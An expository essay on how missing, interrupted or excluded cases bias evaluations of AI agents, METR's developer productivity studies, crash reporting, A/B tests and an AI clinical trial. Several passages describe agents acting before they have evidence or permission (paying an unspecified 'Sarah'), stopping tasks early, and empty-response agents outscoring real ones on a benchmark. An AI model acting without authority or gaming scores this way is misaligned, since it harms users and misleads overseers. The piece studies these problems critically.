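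Some agents stop before the difficult part of a task. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests how a main agent handles its helper agents' reports, which may arrive late, out of date or twice. If the main agent ends the run before the crucial report arrives, it scores zero for handling that report. Without this rule, an agent could raise its average by quitting early, because only the runs in which it waited would count.

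*Everyday Bench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does the opposite. It tested 23 combinations of model and software on 77 everyday jobs, such as planning a trip or choosing a product. Attempts interrupted by a timeout or an execution failure were excluded and retried until one ran cleanly. A user who asks once gets a good result with a probability equal to the chance that an attempt finishes multiplied by the chance that a finished attempt is good. Retrying until an attempt finishes measures only the second chance. If an agent hangs on half of its attempts and does well on 80% of the rest, the user gets a good result 40% of the time, but the benchmark reports 80%.

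That is a reasonable way to measure the quality of finished work. The researchers also allowed 50 minutes per turn, so timeouts may have been rare. If f is about the same for every agent, the ranking also holds. Otherwise, an agent that often hangs is not penalized for it, and readers would need each agent's retry count to see how much this matters.

A third option is to grade whatever the agent has produced when its time runs out. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do this when studying Terminal-Bench, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line. Of the timed-out runs, 11.8% passed, presumably because the agent had done the work but hadn't stopped. Counting every timeout as a failure would have missed these passes.

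Counting a timeout as a failure is what drug trialists call a composite strategy, and its fairness depends on the time limit. More than half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench were timeouts. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex than with Terminus-2. Both are harnesses, which are programs that give a model its tools. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared. With GPT-5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to 5. The gap under the original limit was therefore largely a difference in speed. The time limit should match the use, because speed matters to someone with a deadline but may not matter to someone who leaves an agent running overnight.

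### Failures outside the agent

Counting every unfinished run as a failure would be a mistake too. Suppose two agents each solve 70% of tasks, and an outage at one agent's provider cuts off a random 10% of its runs. If those runs count as failures, that agent scores 63% and looks seven points worse than an equally good one. (A customer who has to put up with the same outages might want the 63%. But then the evaluator should measure outages over months, not over the few days of a test.)

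Leaving out interrupted runs is harmless if the interruption has nothing to do with the agent, the task or how the run would have ended. Dropping a task for every agent is also fair, as long as the reason doesn't depend on any agent's results. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests how much agents can speed up scientific programs, removed three candidate tasks because the checking software would have given every program a score of zero.

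Independent interruptions are less common than they seem. Even if outages are random, longer runs are more likely to be interrupted. With a 5% chance of an outage in each hour, 95% of one-hour runs finish without one, but only 66% of eight-hour runs do. Suppose half of the tasks take an hour and the agent solves 90% of them, while the other half take eight hours and it solves 40%. Its true success rate is 65%, but its rate among uninterrupted runs is 69%, because the outages removed more of the harder, eight-hour tasks. Rerunning the interrupted tasks would restore the balance between long and short ones.

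An agent can also trigger what looks like an infrastructure failure. Buchanan and colleagues describe an earlier audit of Terminal-Bench by the AI company Z.ai. Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, crashed because the test environments lacked a package of standard utilities. In one task, programs that used all the visible processor cores ran out of memory. Z.ai found that fixing the environments raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. The fault for a crash like Claude Code's is debatable, because the test's designers could have installed the package, but a customer's computer might also lack it, and the agent would crash there.

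In their breakdown of failures, Buchanan and colleagues kept only runs that ended in a pass, a wrong answer or a timeout. This removed about 27% of the runs, for reasons such as provider interruptions, login errors and crashes of the sandbox, the isolated computer on which an agent works. They don't break this figure down by agent. The exclusion would do little harm if every agent lost about 27% of its runs for reasons like a failed login, but it would make an agent that tended to crash its own sandbox look better than it is.

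Runs lost to infrastructure failures can be spread very unevenly across systems. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on jobs like refunding a duplicate charge, using ten combinations of model and harness. In a side experiment, infrastructure failures left 194 of 1,980 runs without a score. All 194 came from the four combinations that used DeepSeek or Qwen models, and the Qwen combinations lost so many runs that the researchers reported no accuracy for them.

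In most of their analyses, Lin and colleagues leave out unscored runs and report coverage, the number of scored runs divided by the number planned. When they compare two harnesses for the same model, they count unscored runs as failures instead. The two rules gave identical results in the main experiment because it had no unscored runs. When an experiment does have unscored runs, calculating the scores both ways is an easy way to check whether the ranking depends on the rule.

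Liu and colleagues have the most complete rules of these evaluations. If an infrastructure failure stops a run, they replace it with a run fixed in advance and keep the new result whatever it is. This prevents anyone from rerunning an agent until its score looks good. Failures that the agent causes, including wrong output and running out of memory, count against it. If a run times out, the result of checking the agent's program counts. They also release every run, including the failed and replaced ones, so a reader who disagrees about the cause of a failure can recalculate the scores.

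### Refusals and requests for help

One of the hardest cases in Accelerate Bench involved a safety filter. Claude Opus 5.5's provider, Anthropic, stopped three of its 32 runs because automatic checks had flagged them as cybersecurity or biology. The tasks were about making scientific programs faster. Its score depends on what happens to the three runs:

- 59.4% if they count as failures, as in the main results
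- 65.6% if they are left out
- 65.2% if the results of another Claude model, Sonnet 5.5, take their place.

The model ranks second of 16 on all three figures, but they measure different things. Claude Code normally passes a customer's flagged request to an older Claude model and continues. The test setup sent every request to the model under evaluation, so this couldn't happen. The first figure describes Opus 5.5 with its filter and no substitute. The second covers only tasks that don't set off the filter, which may not help a customer who can't identify those tasks in advance. The third is a rough guess at what a customer would get. Liu and colleagues note that other evaluators make different choices, with Vals AI publishing scores both with the substitute and with refusals counted as failures, and Artificial Analysis treating an attempt that a substitute finished like any other.

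In other cases the agent itself stops, sometimes rightly. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that scoring agents only on completed tasks rewards them for carrying on when they lack information or permission. One of their examples is an agent told to give Sarah a bonus, without being told which Sarah. If the agent picks one and has a chance p of being right, its expected score is p. If it stops to ask, and the test counts the task as unfinished, it scores zero, so guessing scores higher on average for any p above zero.

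A penalty changes this. If the agent loses c points for paying the wrong Sarah and none for asking, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − c × (1 − p). This is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c), so with a penalty of 4 points, the agent should guess only if it is more than 80% sure.

Many tests have no such penalty. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite the creators of HAL, a leaderboard for agents, who observed that graders of web agents gave zero both to an agent that declined a task and to one that leaked the user's credit card number. Such scores don't distinguish a cautious agent from a dangerous one.

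Lin and colleagues' results show how much this can hide. On tasks that called for a single action, GLM-5.2 succeeded 32.1% of the time with a harness called ZCode and 31.3% of the time with one called Inspect. The failures were quite different:

| GLM-5.2 | Succeeded | Acted before it had the evidence | Took no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ZCode | 32% | 66% | 1% |
| With Inspect | 31% | 29% | 37% |

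Acting early isn't always harmful, since some of those customers were presumably owed the refund. But a business would often prefer the second pattern, because an unsent refund is usually easier to fix than one sent to the wrong person.

The same issue affects the two agents at the start. B had the higher success rate across all 100 tasks, but it gave 38 wrong answers for somebody to find, while A gave 12. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses w points, and an unfinished task scores 0. A then scores 48 − 12w and B scores 57 − 38w. A is the better agent if w is more than 9/26, which means a wrong answer does more than about 35% as much harm as a right answer does good.

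Accelerate Bench's main score, the average share of running time saved, similarly gives zero both to programs that produce wrong results and to correct programs that are no faster than the original. GPT-6.1 Terra's programs were correct on all 32 tasks, but it scored 37.9%, below Kimi K3, which scored 42.5% with 28 correct. The researchers also publish the number of correct programs, so readers who care more about correctness than speed can see the difference.

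An evaluation can also give too much credit for inaction. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a finding that an agent returning empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, which was higher than GPT-4o's score. Similarly, a safety test that checked only for harmful actions would count a crashed run as good behaviour, because the run did nothing. Lin and colleagues avoid this by not treating unscored runs as refusals. In tasks where the agent should do nothing, they also require it to finish the necessary checks first. Agents stopped too early in 22% to 63% of those tasks, depending on the model and harness.

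If a person answers the agent's question or takes over, the final result is the work of both. Suppose 20 of A's 40 unfinished tasks ended in requests for help, and staff then completed 18 of them correctly. A and the staff together would get 66 of 100 right. As with a safety driver, the right figure depends on whether the helpers will stay. It is 66 for a company that keeps staff on hand, which should also count the 20 interruptions against the agent, and 48 for one that wants to leave the agent unattended.

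### The 30-second rule for car crashes

Regulators must decide whether a crash counts against a driving system when the driver takes over just before impact. Suppose the system hands control back to the driver one second before 30 of its 100 crashes. If regulators count only crashes in which the system was on at impact, the total is 70. A software update that handed back control before every crash would reduce the total to zero without preventing any of them.

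An American rule closes this loophole. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* has required certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes if automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The order covers automated driving systems, which are meant to do all the driving under set conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed but needs the driver's full attention. In the example, all 100 crashes would meet the 30-second condition both before and after the update.

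Like an intention-to-treat analysis, the rule still assigns a case to the system after somebody else has taken over, but only for 30 seconds. It also includes some crashes that the automation had no part in, such as one where a driver takes over and runs a red light 20 seconds later. NHTSA defends the threshold in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) on the grounds that handing over takes time and drivers may be confused about whether the car is driving itself. NHTSA uses the reports as an early warning of defects, so including a few irrelevant crashes does less harm than missing relevant ones. Anyone who uses the reports to assign blame would have to look at each crash individually.

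The largest gap is crashes that a driver prevents. NHTSA declined in 2026 to require reports of near misses, because of the extra work for companies.

Companies also don't hear about every crash. Most cars with Level 2 systems belong to private owners, and some can't send the manufacturer much data. The manufacturer may then learn of a crash only if the owner complains, and may never learn that the automation was on. NHTSA warns that a company whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes than a competitor because it finds out about more of them. A company can therefore improve its apparent record by collecting less data.

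The two kinds of technology also have different reporting thresholds. For both, companies must report a crash that kills somebody, sends somebody to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, they must also report crashes after which a vehicle needed towing, and many that only damaged property. A low-speed crash between a Level 2 car and a parked car may never appear in the data, even if the Level 2 car's maker knows about it.

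Finally, the reports lack a denominator, because companies don't have to say how many vehicles they have on the road or how far they drive. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable crashes a year involving automated driving systems and 3,704 involving Level 2 systems, but nobody can tell from those numbers which technology is safer. The agency says that the programme isn't meant for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that adding mileage would change its focus and the burden on companies. NHTSA can still ask for mileage when it investigates a particular company.

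NHTSA last amended the order in April 2025, when it stopped requiring reports of many minor collisions. Federal agencies need approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to collect such information, and OMB granted three years' approval in March 2023. In May 2026, after considering fourteen public comments, NHTSA asked for three more years and left the order unchanged. It also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and says it will keep considering the 30-second threshold during that process. OMB lists a separate NHTSA plan for assessing automated driving systems that would include ways to predict and track their safety outcomes.

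## Experiments in which the AI changed who took part

Researchers running an experiment have more control than a regulator waiting for crash reports, because they decide who gets the AI and can try to follow up every case. But participants still choose whether to join, which work to bring and whether to finish it, and their opinion of the AI can affect all three choices.

Selection before random assignment narrows the range of people or tasks that the result describes, but the comparison within that range is still fair. If people or tasks drop out after assignment, the two arms may no longer be alike, and the comparison may be wrong.

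Suppose a developer has 20 programming tasks. Ten are short and take 2 hours each, with or without AI. The other ten are long and take 10 hours each without AI but 7 with it. Random assignment happens to put five of each kind in each arm.

| | Average time with AI | Average time without AI | Apparent effect of AI on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer submits and finishes all 20 tasks | 4.5 hours | 6 hours | −25% |
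| Developer withholds the long tasks before assignment | 2 hours | 2 hours | 0% |
| Developer gives up on three of the five long tasks assigned to be done without AI | 4.5 hours | 4.3 hours | +5% |

The 0% is correct for short tasks and misleading only if applied to long ones. The +5% is wrong for every group of tasks, since AI didn't slow down any task. It arises because the AI arm still has five long tasks while the other arm has only two.

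### METR's second developer experiment

Both problems affected an experiment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In its first study, with data from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. METR started a second study in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed this. Becker, Rush and colleagues explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that METR came to see the new data as an unreliable measure of how much AI was helping.

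In the second study, 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. They chose tasks from their own projects and described each one before METR randomly assigned whether AI was allowed or forbidden for it. They then recorded how long each task took.

| | Change in task time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
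| Second study, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. The groups behind the +19% and −18% estimates also differ, because only ten of the original 16 participants came back.

Most of the problems arose before assignment. More developers than before said they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, so the study lacked the people who expected the most from AI. In surveys, 30% to 50% of participants told METR that they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do tasks on which AI was forbidden.

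The comparison is still fair for the tasks that entered the study. It remains fair when a developer stops submitting tasks halfway through, because METR randomised tasks rather than people. Although the developer has already joined, leaving out later tasks is still selection before assignment.

Some developers were less likely to complete tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI, and one completed none of them. These tasks were lost after assignment, and more were lost from the no-AI arm than from the other. METR considered this less severe than the selection of developers and tasks, but METR's post does not include the number of unfinished tasks in each arm, which readers would need to calculate bounds on the error.

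The measurements had problems too. Developers who used AI agents often worked on something else while the agent was running, and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Some also said that the finished work differed between the arms, for example in how many tests they wrote, so a task could take less time because the developer did less work. Following every task to completion wouldn't solve either problem.

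### Is the estimate a lower bound?

METR argues that its estimate is probably a lower bound on how much AI speeds up these developers, because the developers and tasks missing from the study are those that AI would speed up most. If the new developers withheld a fifth of their tasks, and AI would have halved the time for those, the average saving across all tasks would be 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 13%, rather than 4%.

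The argument depends on developers being able to tell which tasks AI helps with. This is somewhat doubtful, because participants in the first study overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. But developers could greatly overestimate AI's benefit overall and still be right that it helps more with one task than another.

METR's data allow a partial check, because developers estimated how long each task would take with and without AI before they knew its assignment. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis by an outside blogger, found a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, 12% for tasks on which the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% for the others. This supports METR's argument about the direction of the error. The evidence is weak, though, because TFD gives no confidence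 intervals and chose the one-hour threshold partly for the large difference it produced.

TFD also made a rough allowance for the missing tasks and developers and estimated a speed-up of 20%. This assumes that half of the tasks and developers are missing, and uses the developer with the largest estimated speed-up, 25%, to represent the missing developers. TFD chose values that lean towards a large effect and doesn't present the 20% as a best guess. The figure suggests that even fairly generous assumptions of this kind don't produce a doubling of speed from METR's data. These assumptions could still be too cautious, because the tasks people refused to do by hand may be unlike any in the sample.

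The unfinished tasks could bias the estimate in either direction. In the 20-task example, giving up on long tasks made AI look worse, which would fit METR's argument. But as far as TFD can tell, METR's analysis adjusts for how long the developer expected each task to take without AI. This would remove much of the error if developers gave up on tasks simply because they expected them to be long. The direction of the remaining error depends on whether the abandoned tasks would have taken more or less time than expected. If developers gave up on tasks that were harder than expected, the AI-forbidden arm lost its slowest tasks and the study underestimates AI's benefit. If they mostly skipped tedious tasks that would have gone faster than expected, the study overestimates the benefit.

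The developer who completed no AI-forbidden tasks contributes completion times only to the AI-allowed arm. If that person usually beats their own estimates, AI will look better than it is. An analyst can avoid this by leaving out all of that developer's tasks, including those done with AI. Because each developer's tasks were randomised separately from everyone else's, this would limit the result to the other 56 developers but keep the arms comparable.

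It also matters which quantity the estimate is a lower bound on. In a May 2026 note, METR distinguished between the time AI saves on the tasks people did before they had it ("old tasks"), the time it saves on the tasks they choose now that they have it ("new tasks"), and the increase in the value of their work. In its example, an engineer works eight hours a day, producing four documents and four code changes that take an hour each. AI then halves the time for a code change, so the same work takes 6 hours instead of 8, a gain of 33%. But the engineer still works 8 hours and now produces four documents and eight code changes, which would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%.

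If the engineer divides the time sensibly, the gain in value lies between the gain on old tasks and the gain on new ones. In the example, when AI makes code changes five times as fast, those gains are 67% and 200%, and the gain in value is 124% under one assumption about how the engineer values the two kinds of work.

Some of the tasks that developers withheld from METR's experiment may be ones they would never have bothered with before AI made them quicker. A task that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI adds 18 hours to the time saved, but it may be worth only 2 hours' work to the developer. METR thinks the tasks in its two studies lay somewhere between those developers did before AI and those they do now. Its estimate is therefore more likely to be a lower bound on the time saved on developers' current tasks than on the value AI adds to their work.

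METR is probably right about the direction of the bias, but we can't tell from the argument how far the true figure is from the estimate. The confidence intervals also still apply, because even if selection makes estimates too low on average, chance can make the estimate from a single study too high. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speed-up has grown.

### What METR tried next

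In its February post, METR listed six ways to continue. One was to run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, because developers who won't give up AI for months might do so for a few days. Another was to give all developers the same fixed task, so that none could withhold the tasks AI was best at.

Another option was to randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but METR expects that even more of them would refuse to join and that the experiment would be worse at detecting an effect. If people learn their assignment after joining, those assigned to work without AI may also quit, which is a more serious problem than selection before assignment.

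The remaining three options were questionnaires, observational data on how people use AI, and tests of what AI agents can do by themselves. None of these requires anyone to work without AI.

A week before the February post, METR researcher Amy Deng published an observational study of whether 5,305 transcripts of METR staff using the coding agent Claude Code could provide an upper bound on the productivity gain. Transcripts have the opposite selection problem from the experiment because they cover only tasks for which somebody chose to use the agent, and people tend to choose it where it helps most.

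Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. They said it made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been the most likely to do so. METR's own staff reported the smallest increase in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first study. The median respondent also thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's first experiment was measuring a slowdown at that time, but it studied different people and measured time rather than value.

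METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) reports a pilot of the fixed-task design. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

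This design removes the main reasons developers had for not taking part, since nobody has to work without AI or chooses the task. But it answers a narrower question, because the 1.8 compares a newer model with an older one on a single task. Comparing the newer model with no AI would also require measuring how much Opus 4.6 helps.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had access to confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check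 how METR weighed it.

### Sample ratio mismatch

Loss after assignment can often be detected by counting the cases in each arm, but selection before assignment can't. Companies that run websites and apps routinely make this check in A/B tests, which randomly show some users version A of a product and others version B. They look for a sample ratio mismatch, which occurs when the numbers of users in the data differ from the planned split by more than would be expected by chance.

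Suppose a company plans an equal split and its data contain 50,500 users of A and 49,000 users of B. That is 50.75% against 49.25%, which looks harmless. With 99,500 users in total, the expected number in each arm is 49,750, and the chi-square statistic adds up the squared differences from it:

χ² = (50,500 − 49,750)² / 49,750 + (49,000 − 49,750)² / 49,750 = 22.6.

If the split were really equal, a χ² value this large would occur by chance about twice in a million tests. With a tenth as many users, 5,050 and 4,900, the percentages would be the same, but χ² would be only 2.3, and a value that large would occur by chance about 13% of the time. Evaluators therefore can't detect a mismatch from the percentages alone.

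According to Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing*, the company's software hides an experiment's results until the experiment passes the check. An experiment fails if the probability is below 0.0005.

A test at MSN, Microsoft's news site, shows the danger of ignoring a mismatch. A team increased the number of cards in a carousel (a rotating display of pictures) from 12 to 16 and expected users to engage with it more. The results showed less engagement, but the experiment had failed the check. Some people who saw 16 cards had clicked so much that a bot-detection program misclassified them as bots and removed them from the data. After the team fixed this, the results showed that the longer carousel had significantly increased engagement.

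The 1,500 users missing from version B in the calculation could produce such a reversal. Suppose each arm started with 50,500 users, of whom 10,100 clicked on something in A and 10,600 in B. Version B has the higher click rate, 21% to 20%. If a filter then deletes 1,500 of the users who clicked in B, about 3% of that arm, B's rate falls to 18.6% (9,100 of 49,000) and B looks worse than A.

Mismatches are fairly common. Microsoft found them in about 6% of its A/B tests. At a threshold of 0.0005, chance would produce them in only 0.05% of tests, so nearly all of Microsoft's mismatches must have had a real cause. LinkedIn used to find them in about 10% of its "triggered" tests, which analyse only users who meet some condition, such as having visited a particular page.

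Triggered tests are riskier because the change under test can affect who meets the condition for being included in the analysis. Microsoft gives the example of a shop that adds a box for coupon codes to its checkout page and then analyses only the users who saw the box. Users of the old version never see it, so they drop out of the analysis. The shop should instead count everyone in either arm who reached the checkout page.

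Fabijan and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments*, compare a mismatch to a fever, which shows that something is wrong but not what. They classify the causes, drawing on experiments in more than 25 products at four companies. A mismatch can arise when the software assigns users, while the experiment is running, when the software processes the logs, or when an analyst picks a subgroup. For example, a version that makes pages load faster can cause a mismatch because more of its usage data reach the server.

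The check applies only to whatever the company randomised. If the company randomised users, it has to count users, because a difference in the number of sessions might just mean that people like one version more. Passing the check also doesn't prove that the arms are alike, because the counts would still match if version A lost 1,500 bored users and version B lost 1,500 enthusiastic ones.

In a small experiment, even a large loss can pass the χ² test. Suppose METR had assigned 400 tasks to each arm, and developers had finished all of the AI-allowed tasks but only 350 of the others. Then χ² would be 50²/750, or 3.3. The probability of a gap at least that large by chance would be about 7%, far above Microsoft's threshold, even though an eighth of one arm was missing. When researchers know exactly how many cases they assigned to each arm, it is better to compare the losses directly. A loss of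 50 out of 400 in one arm and none in the other is far too large a difference to be due to chance.

### An audit whose accounts could be banned

The company under evaluation may be able to remove cases from the experiment. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used accounts run by the language model GPT-4o to study, from outside the company, how the social network X chooses posts for its users. X tries to detect automated accounts and can lock or suspend them.

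The researchers wrote 14 personas, each with an age, gender, home town, education and political outlook, and planned 80 accounts for each. A quarter of the accounts had a profile that matched the persona. The others differed in one respect that X could observe or guess: the location of their internet address, their stated age, or the gender suggested by their name. GPT-4o was given the same instructions for all 80 accounts of a persona, so a difference in the posts those accounts received should reflect how X responded to the profile. The accounts browsed X for 24 days from the US election on 5 November 2024.

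The paper's abstract gives the number of deployed accounts as 1,120, but that was the plan. Verification failed for 294 of them when the researchers tried to create them, which left 826. Subtracting the deployed accounts from the 280 planned for each condition gives the losses:

| Profile | Deployed, of 280 planned | Never deployed | Average days active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the persona | 219 | 61 (22%) | 13.2 |
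| Different location | 191 | 89 (32%) | 13.4 |
| Different age | 209 | 71 (25%) | 13.3 |
| Different gender | 207 | 73 (26%) | 12.8 |

To check for unequal loss, Morosini and colleagues tested whether the number of days an account was active depended on its condition, allowing for differences between personas. They found no significant difference (P = 0.81 for location, 0.92 for age and 0.30 for gender). This test includes only the 826 accounts they managed to deploy, so it leaves out the largest loss, the accounts that never started. A chi-square test on those accounts gives a P value of about 0.06 across the four conditions. The difference could be due to chance, but the gap between 22% and 32% is large enough to deserve an explanation.

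Morosini and colleagues argue that these early failures can't bias the comparison, because accounts with the same persona and condition are copies that follow the same instructions. On their account, losing some of them only makes the estimates less precise. This is a strong argument, though it wouldn't work in an experiment on people, who aren't copies of one another.

The match between the copies isn't quite complete, because they differed in their names, exact birth dates, internet connections and creation times. The failures also happened after assignment, since the profile that X verified already had the changed location, age or gender. If X rejected the connections it found most suspicious, and also showed different posts to accounts it suspected, the surviving accounts in each condition might not be comparable. Nothing in the paper suggests that X did this, and the possible error is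 probably small.

Unequal losses matter less for the audit's main finding. Posts that the researchers classed as right-leaning made up a 23% larger share of X's algorithmic feed than of its chronological feed (95% confidence interval 16% to 32%). Every account browsed both feeds, so losing more accounts from one condition doesn't bias the comparison towards either feed. However, the finding describes only the kinds of account that X let through.

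The average number of active days also can't rule out informative censoring. If X had suspended accounts in one condition after they saw many toxic posts, and accounts in another after they saw few, the averages could still have been equal. Because the researchers logged every post, they could do a better check by comparing what the accounts had seen just before they were suspended.

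## Bounds and sensitivity analysis, worked on a clinical trial of a language model

If a trial's report gives the number of missing outcomes in each arm, a reader can calculate how much those outcomes could change the result. METR's post doesn't give these numbers, but *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) gives them for a large trial in Kenya. The trial tested AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit. The tool shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor problem and red for a critical one.

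The trial ran in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi owned by the company Penda Health. Most patients there see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma who works without a doctor in the room. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and counted each patient in the arm of the officer who treated them. Patients didn't know which arm they were in.

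The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants who didn't know the patient's arm phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and called daily if nobody answered. Two members of a panel of six family doctors then judged each reported event.

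Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The adjusted ratio of the odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) with AI Consult to the odds without it was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favours the AI, but this interval includes 1, so the trial didn't show that AI Consult helped patients recover. The panel did rate the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans as better with it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors with almost the same tool, over about 40,000 visits to the same chain of clinics.

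### More failures but a lower odds ratio

The AI arm had eight more failures and a higher failure rate, yet the adjusted odds ratio favours the AI. The unadjusted ratio is (102/4,591) / (94/4,560), or 1.08. The NPR story *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (Michigan Public, 2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, adding that it wasn't statistically significant. That figure comes from the adjusted ratio.

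The likely explanation is that the two arms treated patients in different clinics. With only 103 clinicians to assign, chance can leave a clinic with many AI users and few others. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI arm's patients but 9% of the control arm's, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If the AI arm had more patients from clinics where treatment often fails, it could have more failures overall even if the AI helped in every clinic. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

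| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with many failures | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with few failures | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) | 24 of 3,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 96 of 4,000 (2.4%) | 64 of 4,000 (1.6%) |

Agweyu and colleagues' statistical model compares patients within clinics and allows for differences between clinicians, so one busy clinician with many failures has less influence than in the raw totals. The estimates favoured the AI in 14 of the 16 clinics, but the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all clinics, which makes this weaker evidence than it sounds.

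The adjusted result is probably the better estimate of the AI's effect, because the clinics were divided so unevenly. It is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. The raw difference is 1.5 more failures per 1,000, with an interval from about four fewer to seven more. Both intervals include zero. The trial was designed to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, and a coauthor told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

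### Patients missing from the analysis

Of the patients who met the entry criteria, 10,591 agreed to take part. The researchers excluded 889 of them before the comparison: 570 whose clinician hadn't consented to join the trial, 306 who saw clinicians from both arms, and 13 whose medical record they couldn't find. More patients then dropped out of each arm:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
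| Patients after the first exclusions | 4,888 | 4,814 |
| Withdrew | 4 | 7 |
| Lost to follow-up | 61 | 29 |
| Saw several clinicians from the same arm | 130 | 124 |
| Analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |

In total, 1,244 of the 10,591 patients (12%) are missing from an analysis that Agweyu and colleagues call intention-to-treat.

Their account of the exclusions is inconsistent. In the methods section, they define protocol deviations as visits in which a clinician from the other arm treated the patient, and say they kept these visits in the intention-to-treat analysis. But the flow diagram excludes the 306 patients who saw clinicians from both arms, and its numbers add up only without those patients. In the results section, they attribute the exclusion of another 254 patients to possible confusion about the patients' arm. In the diagram, these are the 130 and 124 patients who saw several clinicians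 from the same arm, so their arm should have been clear.

Leaving out the 570 patients does little harm if their clinicians never entered the trial. Excluding patients who saw a second clinician is harder to defend. Some did so because a shift ended, which has nothing to do with their health, but others had a follow-up review, which a sicker patient is more likely to need. A red alert might also lead a clinician to involve a colleague. The researchers could have kept all these patients and counted each in the arm of the first clinician who saw them.

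Loss to follow-up was rare but twice as common in the AI arm (61 patients, 1.3%) as in the control arm (29 patients, 0.6%). If each patient's loss were independent of the others', chance would produce a gap this large about once in 1,000 trials. The uneven mix of clinics could explain the gap, for instance if patients at some clinics were harder to reach by phone. Agweyu and colleagues used a complete-case analysis because so few outcomes were missing. This assumes that the missing patients failed at the same rate as the others in their arm, which would mean about one failure in each missing group. Their actual failure rate could be higher or lower, because a patient may not answer the phone because they are in hospital or because they feel fine.

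The calculations below use the raw counts of 4,754 patients in the AI arm and 4,683 in the control arm, including the lost patients. They ignore the 11 withdrawals and the clustering of patients by clinician and clinic. Unless stated otherwise, they also leave out the patients the researchers excluded. They show how much the lost patients could affect the result, but don't replace the adjusted estimate.

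### Worst-case bounds

Worst-case bounds assume nothing about why outcomes are missing. Let r be the failure rate among an arm's recorded patients and m the share of its patients whose outcomes are missing. The failure rate for the whole arm is lowest if none of the missing patients failed, and highest if all of them did:

lowest = r × (1 − m), highest = r × (1 − m) + m.

| | With AI | Without AI |
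|---|---|---|
| No lost patient failed | 102 of 4,754 (2.15%) | 94 of 4,683 (2.01%) |
| Every lost patient failed | 163 of 4,754 (3.43%) | 123 of 4,683 (2.63%) |

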